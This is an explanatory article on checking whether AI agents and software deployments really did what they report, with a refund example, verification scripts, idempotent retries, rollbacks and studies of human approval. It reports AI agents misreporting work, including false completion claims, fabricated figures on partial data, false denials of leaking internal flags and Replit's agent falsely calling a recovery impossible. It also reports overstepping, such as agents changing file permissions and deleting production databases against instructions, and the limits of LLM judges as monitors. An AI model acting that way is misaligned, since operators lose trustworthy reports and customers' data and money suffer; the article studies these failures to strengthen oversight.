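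The agents were Llama 3.1 in two sizes, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. None was the strongest model available in 2026, and stronger models may notice missing data more often. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated least overall, in 5.5 per cent of runs, but it fabricated in 27 per cent of runs with partial data.

Tool builders can remove much of the temptation by making incomplete results visible. A database tool that returns the first 50 rows can also return the number of rows that matched:

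```
returned   50
matching   100
complete   false
```

The operator's own check can compare the two counts without asking the agent anything.

### Asking another model to read the transcript

A common way to monitor agents is to have a second language model, called a judge, read the record of a run and decide whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on about 300 of the tau2-bench runs.

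Advani compared them using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A judge that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

No judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt, even when three of them had the official task description, which the agent hadn't been given. The best result, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 after Advani removed the agent's closing message from the transcript. The judges seem to have treated confident wording as evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated transcripts that ended with an assertion about 0.3 closer to "completed" than those that ended with an admission, whatever had happened in the database.

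A much simpler program, a text classifier, did better. It learned from labelled examples which words and word pairs are typical of false successes. On tasks it hadn't seen in training, it reached an AUROC of about 0.83, and it took about a millisecond per run instead of the judge's four seconds.

Advani then asked how many false successes each method would find if people could review only the most suspicious 10 per cent of runs. The classifier found 72 per cent of them, and half of the runs it flagged were false successes. If an operator had 1,000 runs that included 70 false successes, reviewers would read 100 runs, find 50 of the false successes and miss the other 20.

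The best judge found only 13 per cent, but the two percentages aren't fairly comparable because the tests contained different shares of false successes. In the judges' test, roughly 95 of the 200 runs were false successes, so a perfect judge flagging 10 per cent of runs would have found only 21 per cent of them. Advani's figures for the classifier imply a test in which about 7 per cent of runs were false successes, which makes a high percentage much easier to reach. The AUROC doesn't depend on this share, so the classifier's lead on that measure is real.

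The 72 per cent figure may also be too optimistic for new kinds of work. By a rough calculation, it is consistent with the AUROC of 0.94 that the classifier reached when the same tasks could appear in both its training and test data. At the same flag rate, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.83 would normally find less than half of the false successes.

The classifier has learned how agents write, which varies between settings. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.67. It needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting to recover. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style also changed the verdicts of the classifier and the judges in about 20 to 25 per cent of cases. Advani recommends using the classifier to choose which runs to review, and checking the system's state directly for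 important tasks.

Language models can do this work. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than Advani's judges, and gave it a narrower job. The detector lists each checkable claim in a report, looks for matching evidence in the agent's records and quotes what it finds. It caught 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of its alarms were correct. When Yang and colleagues only asked the same model to find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60 per cent, and 79 per cent of its alarms were correct.

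The two studies used different data, so the numbers don't show how well the newer detector would do on Advani's runs. But the gap between the two ways of asking suggests that a judge should check claims one by one instead of giving an overall impression. It also helps to use a fresh judge that didn't do the work, even if it is the same model, as it was for Codex's claims in the robot follow-up. Those percentages cover only false claims, though, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 100.

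Every method in this group depends on the agent's records. If a payment tool returns "refund issued" but the provider never pays, the records support the agent's claim and even a careful judge will accept it. Yang and colleagues also warn against training agents to satisfy an imperfect detector. They cite a model that learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores from a judge but not its accuracy.

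### What code can check in an answer

Kaynar and colleagues first tried a language-model judge that rejected answers it thought were fabricated. It made 118 rejections, of which 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones. They replaced it with a monitor that does as much as possible in ordinary code:

1. It extracts the main values in the answer and looks for them in the tools' output. If none of them appears there, it sends the answer back.
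2. If the answer contains no value to check, it asks the agent to restate its result.
3. For totals, averages and counts, it repeats the calculation from the rows the agent retrieved. It does this before rejecting anything under the first step, because a correct total may not appear in any tool's output.
4. Only then does it ask a language model whether the answer addresses the question that the task asked.

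The agent can revise a rejected answer once, so a mistaken rejection needn't ruin a correct result. The monitor also watches the run after an error appears and can suggest a different approach. With the monitor, the share of correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent and the share of fabricated ones fell from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent. But Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer correct answers with the monitor, although it also fabricated less.

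Most of these checks failed when the data was partial. Fabrication fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent, and a version of the monitor without the language-model step didn't lower it at all. The monitor uses the same data as the agent, so in the revenue example it would add up the same half of the table and get the same wrong total of $32,000. A check that uses the agent's copy of the data can find a mistake in the agent's work, but finding a mistake in the data requires a separate read from the source.

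### Checking a refund from outside the agent

Suppose a customer asks the web shop's support agent to refund a £40 kettle, and the agent replies, "I've refunded £40 to your card and e-mailed you a confirmation." The shop's order page also shows "refunded", but the agent can edit that page, so it isn't independent evidence. To confirm the refund, the operator needs to check the payment provider's records, using a read-only credential that the agent doesn't have.

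The postcondition has the same form as the invoice example from Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues:

C(S′) = [exactly one refund for order 1182] ∧ [its amount is £40] ∧ [it went to the original card] ∧ [the provider has paid it] ∧ [the confirmation went to the customer's address]

This script checks the first four parts. It uses `jq`, a program for querying JSON, the format in which most web services return data:

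```
got=$(curl --silent --fail --max-time 5 \
  -H "Authorization: Bearer $READ_ONLY_KEY" \
  "https://pay.example.com/refunds?order=1182")
if [ $? -ne 0 ] || [ -z "$got" ]; then echo "unknown"; exit 2; fi

echo "$got" | jq -e 'length == 1
  and .[0].amount == 40 and .[0].currency == "GBP"
  and .[0].to == "original_card" and .[0].status == "paid"' > /dev/null
case $? in
  0) echo "met" ;;
  1) echo "not met"; exit 1 ;;
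  *) echo "unknown"; exit 2 ;;
esac
```

The script has to take the order number and amount from the customer's request and the shop's order records. If it took them from the agent's message, an agent that had refunded the wrong order could pass. Checking for exactly one refund catches duplicates that can follow a retry after a timeout.

A refund may be pending for days before the provider pays it. During that time, the script should keep rerunning until a deadline, and the agent should tell the customer that the refund is on its way. Agents can miss the difference between pending and completed actions even when the status is displayed. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a web-browsing agent that gave a wrong final answer while the page still showed an explicit pending status.

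To check the e-mail, the operator can search the mail service's log for one message to the address on the order. The log shows that the service sent the message, as the agent claimed, but not whether the customer read it.

The next decision is what may close the customer's ticket. *Goal-Autopilot* (2026) describes a system for unattended agents in which the agent can't mark its own work as finished. Each stage of a job has a check that a program runs, and the job ends in one of two states, DONE or STALL. If G is the condition that makes the job truly complete, the system guarantees that

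DONE ⇒ G

provided that no check passes when it should fail, that nothing except the checks can set DONE, and that the plan leaves out none of the goal's conditions. The assumptions do most of the work in this proof. The operator can enforce the rule about who sets DONE in the software, but has to test the other two for each kind of task. A check that fails wrongly only sends the job to STALL, which costs time without producing a false claim.

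In the refund example, the agent's message should therefore start the check, and the ticket should close only if the verdict is "met". Checking each of the agent's steps isn't enough, because an agent can complete every call correctly and still refund the wrong customer. Similarly, a robot can place every block correctly and still build the wrong house. When Bai and colleagues told their robot agents whether each grasp and placement had worked, the share of failed attempts that ended in a completion claim fell only from 87.5 to 81.2 per cent.

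### Looking for changes nobody asked for

All five parts of the postcondition can be true even if the agent also changed something else. It may have raised the shop's refund limit to get the payment through, or refunded the wrong order, 1128, before correcting itself. A check of order 1182 would show neither, just as a check of staging alone would have missed the damage in the PocketOS case.

The operator can get a fuller picture by listing every change made under the agent's credentials between the start and end of the job. The list should come from the logs of the payment provider, the database and the mail service, because the agent's own log may leave out side effects. For this job it might look like this:

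```
14:02:11  payments   create refund    order 1182   £40
14:02:13  orders     update status    order 1182   refunded
14:02:15  mail       send message     customer of order 1182
```

Anything beyond these three entries needs an explanation, even if it looks harmless. This check works only if each agent has its own credentials. If an agent shares them with staff or other agents, the operator can't tell who made a change.

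An agent may succeed because it made a change that nobody requested. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' tests, agents came across files they had no permission to read. When the researchers let them change the permissions, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7 to 81.9 per cent. Changing permissions is good problem-solving in a sandbox, but in a company somebody may have locked the file on purpose, and an agent judged only on its answer would be rewarded for opening it.

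### A correct refund reached in the wrong way

The agent may have issued the right refund and changed nothing else, but still broken the shop's rules. For example, it may not have confirmed the customer's identity, or it may have cited a refund policy that doesn't exist. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for such violations in runs that tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, had counted as successes.

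About 27 per cent of GPT-5's successes involved at least one violation, compared with 76 to 78 per cent of Mistral-Large-3's. Kimi-K2-Thinking was in between. The effect on reliability was larger. GPT-5 completed 58 per cent of the retail tasks in all four attempts, but only 24 per cent in all four without a violation.

The count includes minor violations as well as serious ones. Leaving a customer's question unanswered disqualifies a run just as skipping an authorisation does, so these figures don't mean that a quarter or more of the successes were dangerous. GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own. Cao and colleagues read all 131 flagged airline successes themselves and confirmed 94 to 95 per cent of them. Their review suggests that the judge's flags are mostly correct, but it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed.

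One recurring fault of GPT-5 was promising an action after the customer had agreed to it, then never making the tool call. This happened even in runs that the benchmark had scored as successful. A script can catch it by comparing the promises in the conversation with the list of changes.

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea found a similar gap between agents' results and their conduct. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) describe tests of three unnamed models on 12 everyday office and customer-service tasks. Depending on the model and setup, between 15 and 58 per cent of runs were both fully correct and fully safe in how they handled data.

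In one task, the agent handled a refund for a customer whose file contained internal risk flags. The agent noted in its reasoning that it must not share the flags, then disclosed them to the customer and falsely reported that it hadn't. Looking up the refund would not have revealed the disclosure, because it happened in the conversation.

For the kettle refund, the operator needs to check the provider's record, the list of changes, and the conversation together with the order of events in the log. The table shows what each check would reveal in six versions of the job. In all six, the agent says it has refunded £40.

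| What happened | Provider's record | List of changes | Conversation and order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent did everything correctly | Met | Met | Met |
| The agent never requested a refund | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| The agent refunded £400 | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| The refund is right, but the agent also raised the refund limit | Met | Not met | Met |
| The refund is right, but the agent never confirmed the customer's identity | Met | Met | Not met |
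| The refund is right, but the agent told the customer about internal risk flags | Met | Met | Not met |

Code can do part of the work in the last column. It can confirm that the identity check came before the refund, that the amount was within the limit, and that every price and date in the agent's messages appears in the shop's data. It can also search the messages for text copied from the internal notes. That search would miss paraphrases, so a language model has to check the messages for them.

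The two institutes found it best to give the judge narrow, factual questions. "No API keys were disclosed in any email" is easier to judge consistently than a rule against disclosing sensitive information. They also had the judge mark a question as not applicable if the agent never reached the step it concerned, because an agent that leaks nothing only because it crashed before writing to the customer hasn't shown that it can be trusted with sensitive information.

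## What to do when a check fails or cannot decide

Operators should decide in advance how to respond to each verdict. When a system is broken, they will be tempted to rerun the last command, which sometimes makes things worse.

If the verdict is "met", the pipeline or agent continues. If it is "not met", work stops, and the operator can repeat the action (retry), correct the fault (repair) or return to an earlier version or state (rollback). If it is "unknown", the check waits and reads the state again until the deadline, then holds or asks a person. What the check found decides between these options:

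| What the check found | Verdict | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One server of eight still runs the old version | Not met | Retry on that server, then check all eight |
| The new version fails 20% of requests | Not met | Roll back |
| There is still no refund for order 1182 long after the request | Not met | Retry with the same idempotency key |
| There are two refunds for order 1182 | Not met | Repair, because a retry could add a third |
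| The refund request timed out five seconds ago and no refund is visible | Unknown | Wait and read again |
| The monitoring system is down during a canary release | Unknown | Hold, and send customers back to the old version at the deadline |

Holding a canary release at 5 per cent leaves one customer in twenty on a version that nobody can judge. Returning those customers to the old version is easy while it is still running, so that is usually the better choice at the deadline. For a refund, holding means sending no more payments and telling the customer that the shop is looking into it.

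### A refund with a lost reply

A timeout means only that the caller stopped waiting. Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* describes three ways a request can fail. The connection may fail at the start, or the server may stop partway through the work or finish it but lose the connection before replying. If `curl` returns 7, it couldn't connect, so a retry is safe. If it times out and returns 28, any of the three failures may have happened.

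The shop's £40 refund is an example of a finished request with a lost reply:

```
14:00:00  the script asks the payment provider for the refund
14:00:09  the provider records the refund
14:00:10  the script stops waiting and curl returns 28
14:00:11  the reply arrives too late
```

If the script resends the request at 14:00:12, the provider can't tell whether it is a repeat or a second refund that the shop intended, so it may pay both. An idempotency key prevents this. The client creates this identifier for one intended action and sends it with every attempt, and the provider stores it with the result of the first request. When the second request arrives with the same key, the provider returns the stored result and doesn't pay again.

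*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes how a server should respond when a client reuses an idempotency key. If the first request is still running when the repeat arrives, the server should return status 409, and the client can retry the same request later. If the new request has different contents, the server should return 422.

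The client should create the key once and save it before the first attempt, so that a restarted script or agent can find it. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents of the request and a time interval. This is risky if the agent recomputes the key for each attempt. An agent would get a new key if it reworded an e-mail before resending it or retried in the next interval. Two identical purchases in one interval would share a key, and the server would ignore the second.

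Even with an idempotency key, the script should read the state before it repeats an action. Jena and colleagues warn that a server may not respect the key, and keys can expire. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* says that version 1 of its API can remove keys once they are 24 hours old, after which the same key starts a new request. If a refund job fails on Friday and somebody reruns it on Monday, the customer could be paid twice. Version 1 also stores server errors, so a retry with the same key returns the old error instead of trying again. In version 2, a retry attempts to complete the failed work.

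Reading the state isn't sufficient either, because the provider's list of refunds may be a few seconds out of date. The key protects against a stale read, and the read protects against an expired key. This script uses both:

```
refund_count() {
  curl --silent --fail --max-time 5 \
    -H "Authorization: Bearer $READ_ONLY_KEY" \
    "https://pay.example.com/refunds?order=1182" | jq length
}

key=$(cat refund-1182.key) || exit 2   # saved before the first attempt
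for attempt in 1 2 3; do
  case "$(refund_count)" in
    0)      ;;                         # no refund yet
    [1-9]*) break ;;                   # one exists, so don't send another
    *)      echo "unknown"; exit 2 ;;
  esac
  curl --silent --max-time 10 -H "Idempotency-Key: $key" \
    -H "Authorization: Bearer $PAYMENT_KEY" \
    -d "order=1182&amount=40" https://pay.example.com/refunds
  sleep 60
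done
./check-refund.sh
```

The script reads the state before its first request because somebody may be rerunning it after a crash. It stops as soon as any refund exists, including one for the wrong amount, since a second payment wouldn't correct the first. The last line runs the full check of the provider's record, regardless of what the payment request returned.

Adyen, a payment company, also recommends webhooks, which are messages the provider sends to the shop's server. The shop can use them to learn about a payment even if the original reply never arrived.

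Retries can also overload a service that is already failing. Leach recommends increasing the wait exponentially after each failure and adding a random amount, so that thousands of clients don't retry at the same moment. In the Azure OpenAI outage in Sweden, Microsoft found that retries from other services had increased the load on the few instances still healthy.

### How much it helps to check before retrying

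Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested this approach, which they call verify-before-retry, with simulated tools that sometimes timed out, returned old data or did only part of the work. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, mark the customer as active and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice.

A small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, ran each task 25 times per method at three fault levels, for a total of 300 runs. The chance of a timeout was 5 per cent at the low level and 35 per cent at the high one. One version of the agent had instructions to repeat failed calls without checking and to omit idempotency keys. The other ran inside a wrapper, a layer of code around the tools. After an ambiguous response, the wrapper checked the postcondition and allowed one retry, with a key, only if the action hadn't worked.

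The table gives the share of runs in which the agent repeated an effect that should have happened once:

| Task | Fault level | Blind retry | Verify-before-retry | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 0.0502 |
| Activate a customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 0.0622 |
| Activate a customer | High | 72% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| Record an invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 0.0040 |
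| Record an invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 0.0157 |
| Record an invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 0.0002 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Two of the six reductions are not significant by that standard, although the paper's summary says the reduction is significant in every setting. The high-fault results are strong enough to support the main finding without those two.

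The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the keys from the effect of reading the state, because no version of the agent used keys with blind retries. A fifth of the high-fault runs still had duplicates, and the reason is unclear. One likely cause is a stale read that led the wrapper to repeat an action that had already worked. A server that recognised the key would have ignored the repeat, so either the simulated tools didn't enforce the keys or the keys changed between attempts.

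The paper's measure of task success is too generous. With the wrapper, the agent succeeded in every high-fault run of the customer task, yet 20 per cent of those runs had duplicate effects. The task's printed postcondition requires an active customer with an activation time but doesn't cover the welcome message, so a run that sent a customer two messages could still count as a success. Counting any duplicate as a failure would make the wrapper's benefit look larger, with the wrapped agent succeeding in 80 per cent of these runs and the blind agent in at most 28 per cent.

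In a separate experiment on the customer task, at the medium fault level, a version that checked the state but never retried succeeded in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with 72 per cent for the full method and 58 per cent for blind retry. These percentages would fit 50 runs per method. If so, the full method was only four runs behind, and that gap could easily be chance. Retrying would also help more on a network that often loses requests on the way, because the simulator's timeouts happen after the server has received the request.

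Anyone who copies the paper's printed algorithm should change three things:

- It accepts a success response without running the check. A tool that saved half of an invoice and reported success would pass, even though the paper lists this among the failures it wants to handle.
- With one retry allowed, as in the experiment, it sends the retry and returns "failure" without reading the result.
- If the check keeps returning "unknown", the algorithm also returns "failure", which invites the caller to try again.

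The code used in the experiment may differ from the printed version, since the wrapped agent completed every invoice task at the high fault level despite the partial writes. The simulator and the two short tasks differ greatly from real services, so the percentages won't apply directly to them.

### Repairs and rollbacks need checks too

A repair is another change to the system, and people often make it in a hurry. On 9 October 2025, three weeks before the larger Azure Front Door outage, a protection system at Microsoft stopped some faulty customer settings at an early stage. Engineers then cleaned up the stuck settings by hand, which bypassed the protection. Tiwari and colleagues report that the faulty settings spread and crashed servers, affecting availability by about 6 per cent in Europe and 16 per cent in Africa. Microsoft now puts cleanups through the same stages and health checks as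 other changes.

An agent can also do far more than the situation needs. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that later in 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a production environment and began recreating it, causing a 13-hour outage of a cost-reporting service in China. Amazon blamed user error and overly broad permissions. An operator can limit this risk by specifying which resources a repair may change and giving the agent credentials for only those.

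Rolling back is often quicker than repairing because nobody has to understand the fault first. It is safe only if the old version still works with the current data and settings. At Knight Capital, it didn't. The operator should test the old version against the current database before relying on it.

A rollback is itself a deployment, and its commands can mislead in the same way:

```
kubectl --context=shop-prod rollout undo deployment/shop
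kubectl --context=shop-prod rollout status deployment/shop --timeout=5m
```

Like `kubectl apply`, the first command returns 0 before the cluster has replaced any containers. If the earlier description names the image by a tag such as `shop:stable`, and that tag now points to the faulty version, the cluster may start it again. The operator needs to record the old digest as the expected one, read the digest from every instance and repeat the behavioural test. For the shop, delivery on a £35 basket should cost £4 again.

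A rollback can also go out in stages. During the gateway outage that began on 30 September 2026, Microsoft traced part of the problem to an earlier change that had slowed the handling of settings. It reversed the change in one region at 01:15 and checked the results there before continuing. The rollback was complete everywhere an hour later.

Rolling back also requires a good version to return to. On 29 October 2025, Azure Front Door's recovery copy already contained the faulty settings. Tiwari and colleagues say engineers can now return to any earlier saved copy with one click. Keeping several versions helps because the newest may contain a fault nobody has noticed yet.

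### Actions that a rollback cannot undo

Reverting the code leaves its effects in place. If the new shop gave free delivery to the wrong customers for an hour, their orders are still in the database after the rollback, and the shop has to decide whether to honour them. For some actions, no later step fully restores the earlier state, so the important checks have to come first:

| Action | What is possible afterwards | What to check first |
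|---|---|---|
| Sending a message | Sending a correction | The recipients, their number and the final text |
| Making a payment | Asking for the money back | The payee, the amount and any earlier payment |
| Deleting data | Restoring a backup, without later changes | The environment, the number of records and a test restore |
| Changing a database's structure | Changing it back, perhaps without data added since | Whether the old code works with the new structure |

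Suppose a new version of the shop renames the database column `postcode` to `postal_code`. The old code still queries `postcode`, so it fails after a rollback. A safer method is to add the new column and keep the old one, with the new code writing to both. The operator can delete the old column weeks later, when nobody expects to need the old version. Until then, the operator can roll back the code without changing the data.

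Many databases also let the operator check a change before it becomes permanent. This PostgreSQL script deletes the shop's test orders, of which the operator has already counted 212:

```
BEGIN;
WITH gone AS (DELETE FROM orders WHERE is_test RETURNING 1)
SELECT count(*) = 212 AS ok FROM gone \gset
\if :ok
  COMMIT;
\else
  ROLLBACK;
\endif
```

Other users don't see the deletion until `COMMIT`. If the script deleted any other number of orders, it restores them all. `psql`, the program that runs the script, returns 0 in both cases, so the operator still has to read the table afterwards. The count also doesn't include linked records in other tables that the database may delete automatically.

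Backups offer less protection if the same command can delete them. PocketOS's founder said the call that deleted the production database also deleted all its volume-level backups, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The outage lasted 30 hours. Tom's Hardware reports that the cloud provider, Railway, at first indicated it couldn't recover the data, but later did. Railway has since extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, which gives customers time to notice a mistake. A backup in a separate account that the agent's credentials can't access would protect against the same error without relying on the provider.

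### The recovery that Replit's agent called impossible

In July 2025, an AI agent gave false information about whether a rollback could work. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was building an application with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from written instructions. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had told it to make no changes without his permission.

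PC Gamer reports that when Lemkin asked about a rollback, the agent replied that the deletion was irreversible because its command had dropped the tables. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quotes his 19 July post, in which he wrote that the agent had claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it "did work".

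The agent's explanation sounds plausible because dropping a table does remove it from the database, but doing so needn't affect a copy stored elsewhere. The Stack quotes Replit documentation that listed database changes among the things a rollback would reverse, and TechSpot's *Vibe coding dream turns to nightmare as Replit deletes developer's database* reports that Replit's chief executive confirmed the company had backups and a one-click restore. The details of the conversation come from Lemkin's posts, and it isn't clear whether the agent was unaware of the restore function or made up its answer. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones and improving its rollback system.

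If Lemkin had believed the agent's claim that his data couldn't be recovered, he might have abandoned data he could still recover. Before accepting such a claim, an operator should stop anything that is still changing or deleting data, look for backups in the provider's own console and try restoring one into a spare database.

The restored data also needs checking. The operator can compare the number of records with an earlier count, and the date of the newest record shows roughly how much recent work is missing. A count alone would not have been enough in this case, because Lemkin said the agent had also created a 4,000-record database of fictional people. Looking up a few executives and companies he knew to be real would have helped show whether he had the right data back.

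## When a person should verify, and how

Human verification, in which a person observes the outcome themselves, makes sense where an automatic check isn't reliable enough on its own. It is slower and more expensive than running a script, and people are bad at some checks, such as comparing 64-character digests, which nobody should do by eye.

Some postconditions can't be written as code. A script can check that the web shop sent an apology to the right customers, but not whether the message reads like an apology or an excuse. A language model can help assess this, but somebody who knows the customers should read the message before it goes to thousands of them.

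An automatic check can also miss an error because it was written from the same incorrect source as the code. Suppose the sales department approves free delivery on orders over £50, but somebody types £30 into the release notes. A programmer who builds the feature from those notes will probably write the test from them too, so the test will pass even though a £35 order wrongly gets free delivery. CrowdStrike's validator had a similar weakness. A person can find such an error only by checking the original decision, because the release notes contain the same mistake.

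When a new kind of change is introduced, a person should verify the first few by hand and compare the findings with the automated check's results before anyone relies on the check. A check that has worked on a hundred website releases is still unproven on the company's first database migration, because nobody has tested it on the faults that a migration can cause.

If an action is irreversible, the person has to check before the last step. A person who reads the list of 212 test orders before the script deletes them may find a real customer's order among them, which the script's count can't reveal.

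Finally, a missed error may cost so much that even a good check leaves too much risk.

### What a human check is worth

Suppose a company makes 1,000 deployments and 20 of them are wrong. Its automatic check catches 95 per cent of the wrong ones and falsely flags 3 per cent of the good ones. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works with real ones:

```
wrong and flagged          0.95 × 20     = 19
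good but flagged           0.03 × 980    = 29.4
passed                     1,000 − 48.4  = 951.6
wrong among the passed     20 − 19       = 1
chance a pass is wrong     1 / 951.6     ≈ 0.105%
```

People have to review the 48 flagged deployments, about four in ten of which are wrong. It is harder to decide whether they should also review the 952 that passed. If a missed error costs $500,000, the expected loss from each of these is about $525. A human check that finds 70 per cent of the remaining errors reduces that loss by about $368, so it is worth the $50 it costs.

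In general, the check pays if

d × r × L > c

where *d* is the share of the remaining errors that the person finds, *r* is the chance that a passed deployment is wrong, *L* is the cost of a miss and *c* is the cost of the check. The result depends heavily on the first three:

| Assumption | Remaining risk per passed deployment | Value of the human check | Worth $50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $525 | $368 | Yes |
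| A miss costs $50,000 | $53 | $37 | No |
| The verifier reads the same dashboard as the automatic check and finds only 5% of the remaining errors | $525 | $26 | No |
| Four of the 20 errors share a source with the automatic check, and the verifier uses a different source | $2,512 | $1,758 | Yes |
| The same four errors, but the verifier uses the shared source too | $2,512 | $293 | Yes, but most of the risk remains |

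With the other numbers unchanged, the human check costs more than it saves when a missed error costs less than about $68,000, or when the person finds fewer than 9.5 per cent of the remaining errors.

The last two rows show the effect of correlated errors. The automatic check never catches the four errors that share its source, so 4.8 errors get through instead of one. A verifier who goes back to the original requirement might find all of them, but one who reads the same source as the check can find only the 0.8 that it missed for other reasons.

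The 70 per cent figure is the weakest assumption, because a person who verifies all 952 passed deployments will find less than one fault on average, and it is hard to keep looking carefully for something so rare.

### Approving a command and verifying its result

Many coding agents ask a person to approve each command before they run it. Approving a command means deciding that it should run, which is different from verifying that it had the intended effect. A person can rightly approve a deployment command that then changes the wrong cluster, so an approval in the log is not evidence of the outcome. A risky change may need both approval beforehand and verification afterward.

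Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97 per cent of the agent's permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 per cent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention by itself, since most commands are probably safe. An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to work in a coding environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

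The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Their rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the commands, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands regardless of session length.

Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and developers may be more careful when their own files are at risk. But the difference is very large, and the decline during a session fits what the company says about fatigue.

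The testers also added little to the automatic check. In the published counts, they caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, about 5 per cent. They caught 137 of the 937 that it blocked, about 15 per cent. Commands that got past the classifier therefore seem to have been harder for people to spot too, although six is a small number.

Those rates can replace the invented 70 per cent in the deployment example. At the testers' overall rate of 13.6 per cent, a human check would remove about $71 of risk, which is more than its $50 cost. At their rate on the commands that auto mode missed, it would remove only about $27. Neither figure is a forecast, because approving commands is a different task from verifying deployments. But a company that wants to know how much its reviewers add should measure them on errors that its automatic check has missed.

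Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, against 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

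Users seem to give more thought to larger decisions. They reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, though this isn't directly comparable with the rate for single commands, because a plan offers more to disagree with. Even so, reviewing the plan once and verifying the result once probably uses a person's attention better than answering fifty approval prompts in between. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

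A green result can also weaken a person's check through automation bias, the tendency to accept an automatic result without looking for other evidence, or despite evidence against it. A verifier who reads "all checks passed" before opening the shop already has an answer in mind. Anthropic's study doesn't measure this effect, because it compared the testers with auto mode and didn't show them auto mode's verdicts.

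Organisations can test their reviewers as Anthropic did. They can occasionally include a harmless item that a reviewer should reject, such as a staging release with the old delivery charge, and count how many people notice.

### A procedure for the verifier

A human check is more likely to find something the automatic one missed if the verifier follows five rules:

1. Look at the target itself. For the web shop, this means opening the production site, not the pipeline's dashboard, a screenshot or the agent's summary.
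2. Answer a specific question with an observed value. "What does delivery cost on a £35 basket?" requires somebody to fill a basket, while "Is the release all right?" can get a yes from someone who hasn't looked.
3. Write down the observed value before seeing the expected one, where that is practical. Someone who expects £0 may not notice that the page shows £0 for every basket.
4. Don't verify your own work. If an agent made the change, the person who wrote its instructions shouldn't verify it either, because both may have misunderstood the requirement in the same way.
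5. Have the authority to stop the release. A verifier who has to persuade the person responsible for the deadline will be tempted to let small doubts go.

Nuclear facilities have used similar rules for decades. The US Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993) advises the contractors who run the department's facilities on how a separate qualified person should check the position of a valve or switch. It recommends separating the operation from the verification "by time and distance". A verifier who watches an operator read the procedure, find the label and turn the valve will naturally assume the operator did it correctly, even if the operator misread the label. Someone who comes later and works through the procedure alone is likely to find the mistake.

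Checking afterward doesn't work for every task. If a cover's bolts need tightening in a particular order, the finished cover won't show whether the operator followed it. Connecting a temporary wire in the wrong place could shut down critical equipment before anyone checked the work. For such jobs, the guide recommends concurrent dual verification, in which both people identify the component separately and agree on the action, and the verifier watches the operator carry it out.

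| | Independent verification | Concurrent dual verification |
|---|---|---|
| When the verifier looks | After the action, and alone | Before and during the action |
| Example from the guide | Confirming that a valve is closed | Tightening bolts in the right order |
| Example from a deployment | Reading the version on all eight servers | Deleting records from a production database |
| Main weakness | It can come too late to prevent harm | The operator's confidence can influence the verifier |

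Independent verification is therefore the better choice for most deployments. Nobody carried out this kind of review on Knight Capital's eighth server. Before deleting production data, two people should independently identify the database and count the records, then compare their answers, because if one person reads the name aloud and the other nods, only one of them has checked it.

Under the guide's strict rules, a verifier confirms that a valve is closed by trying to turn it further closed, because opening it even slightly could release something hazardous. A read-only account can similarly prevent a deployment's verifier from changing the system while checking it.

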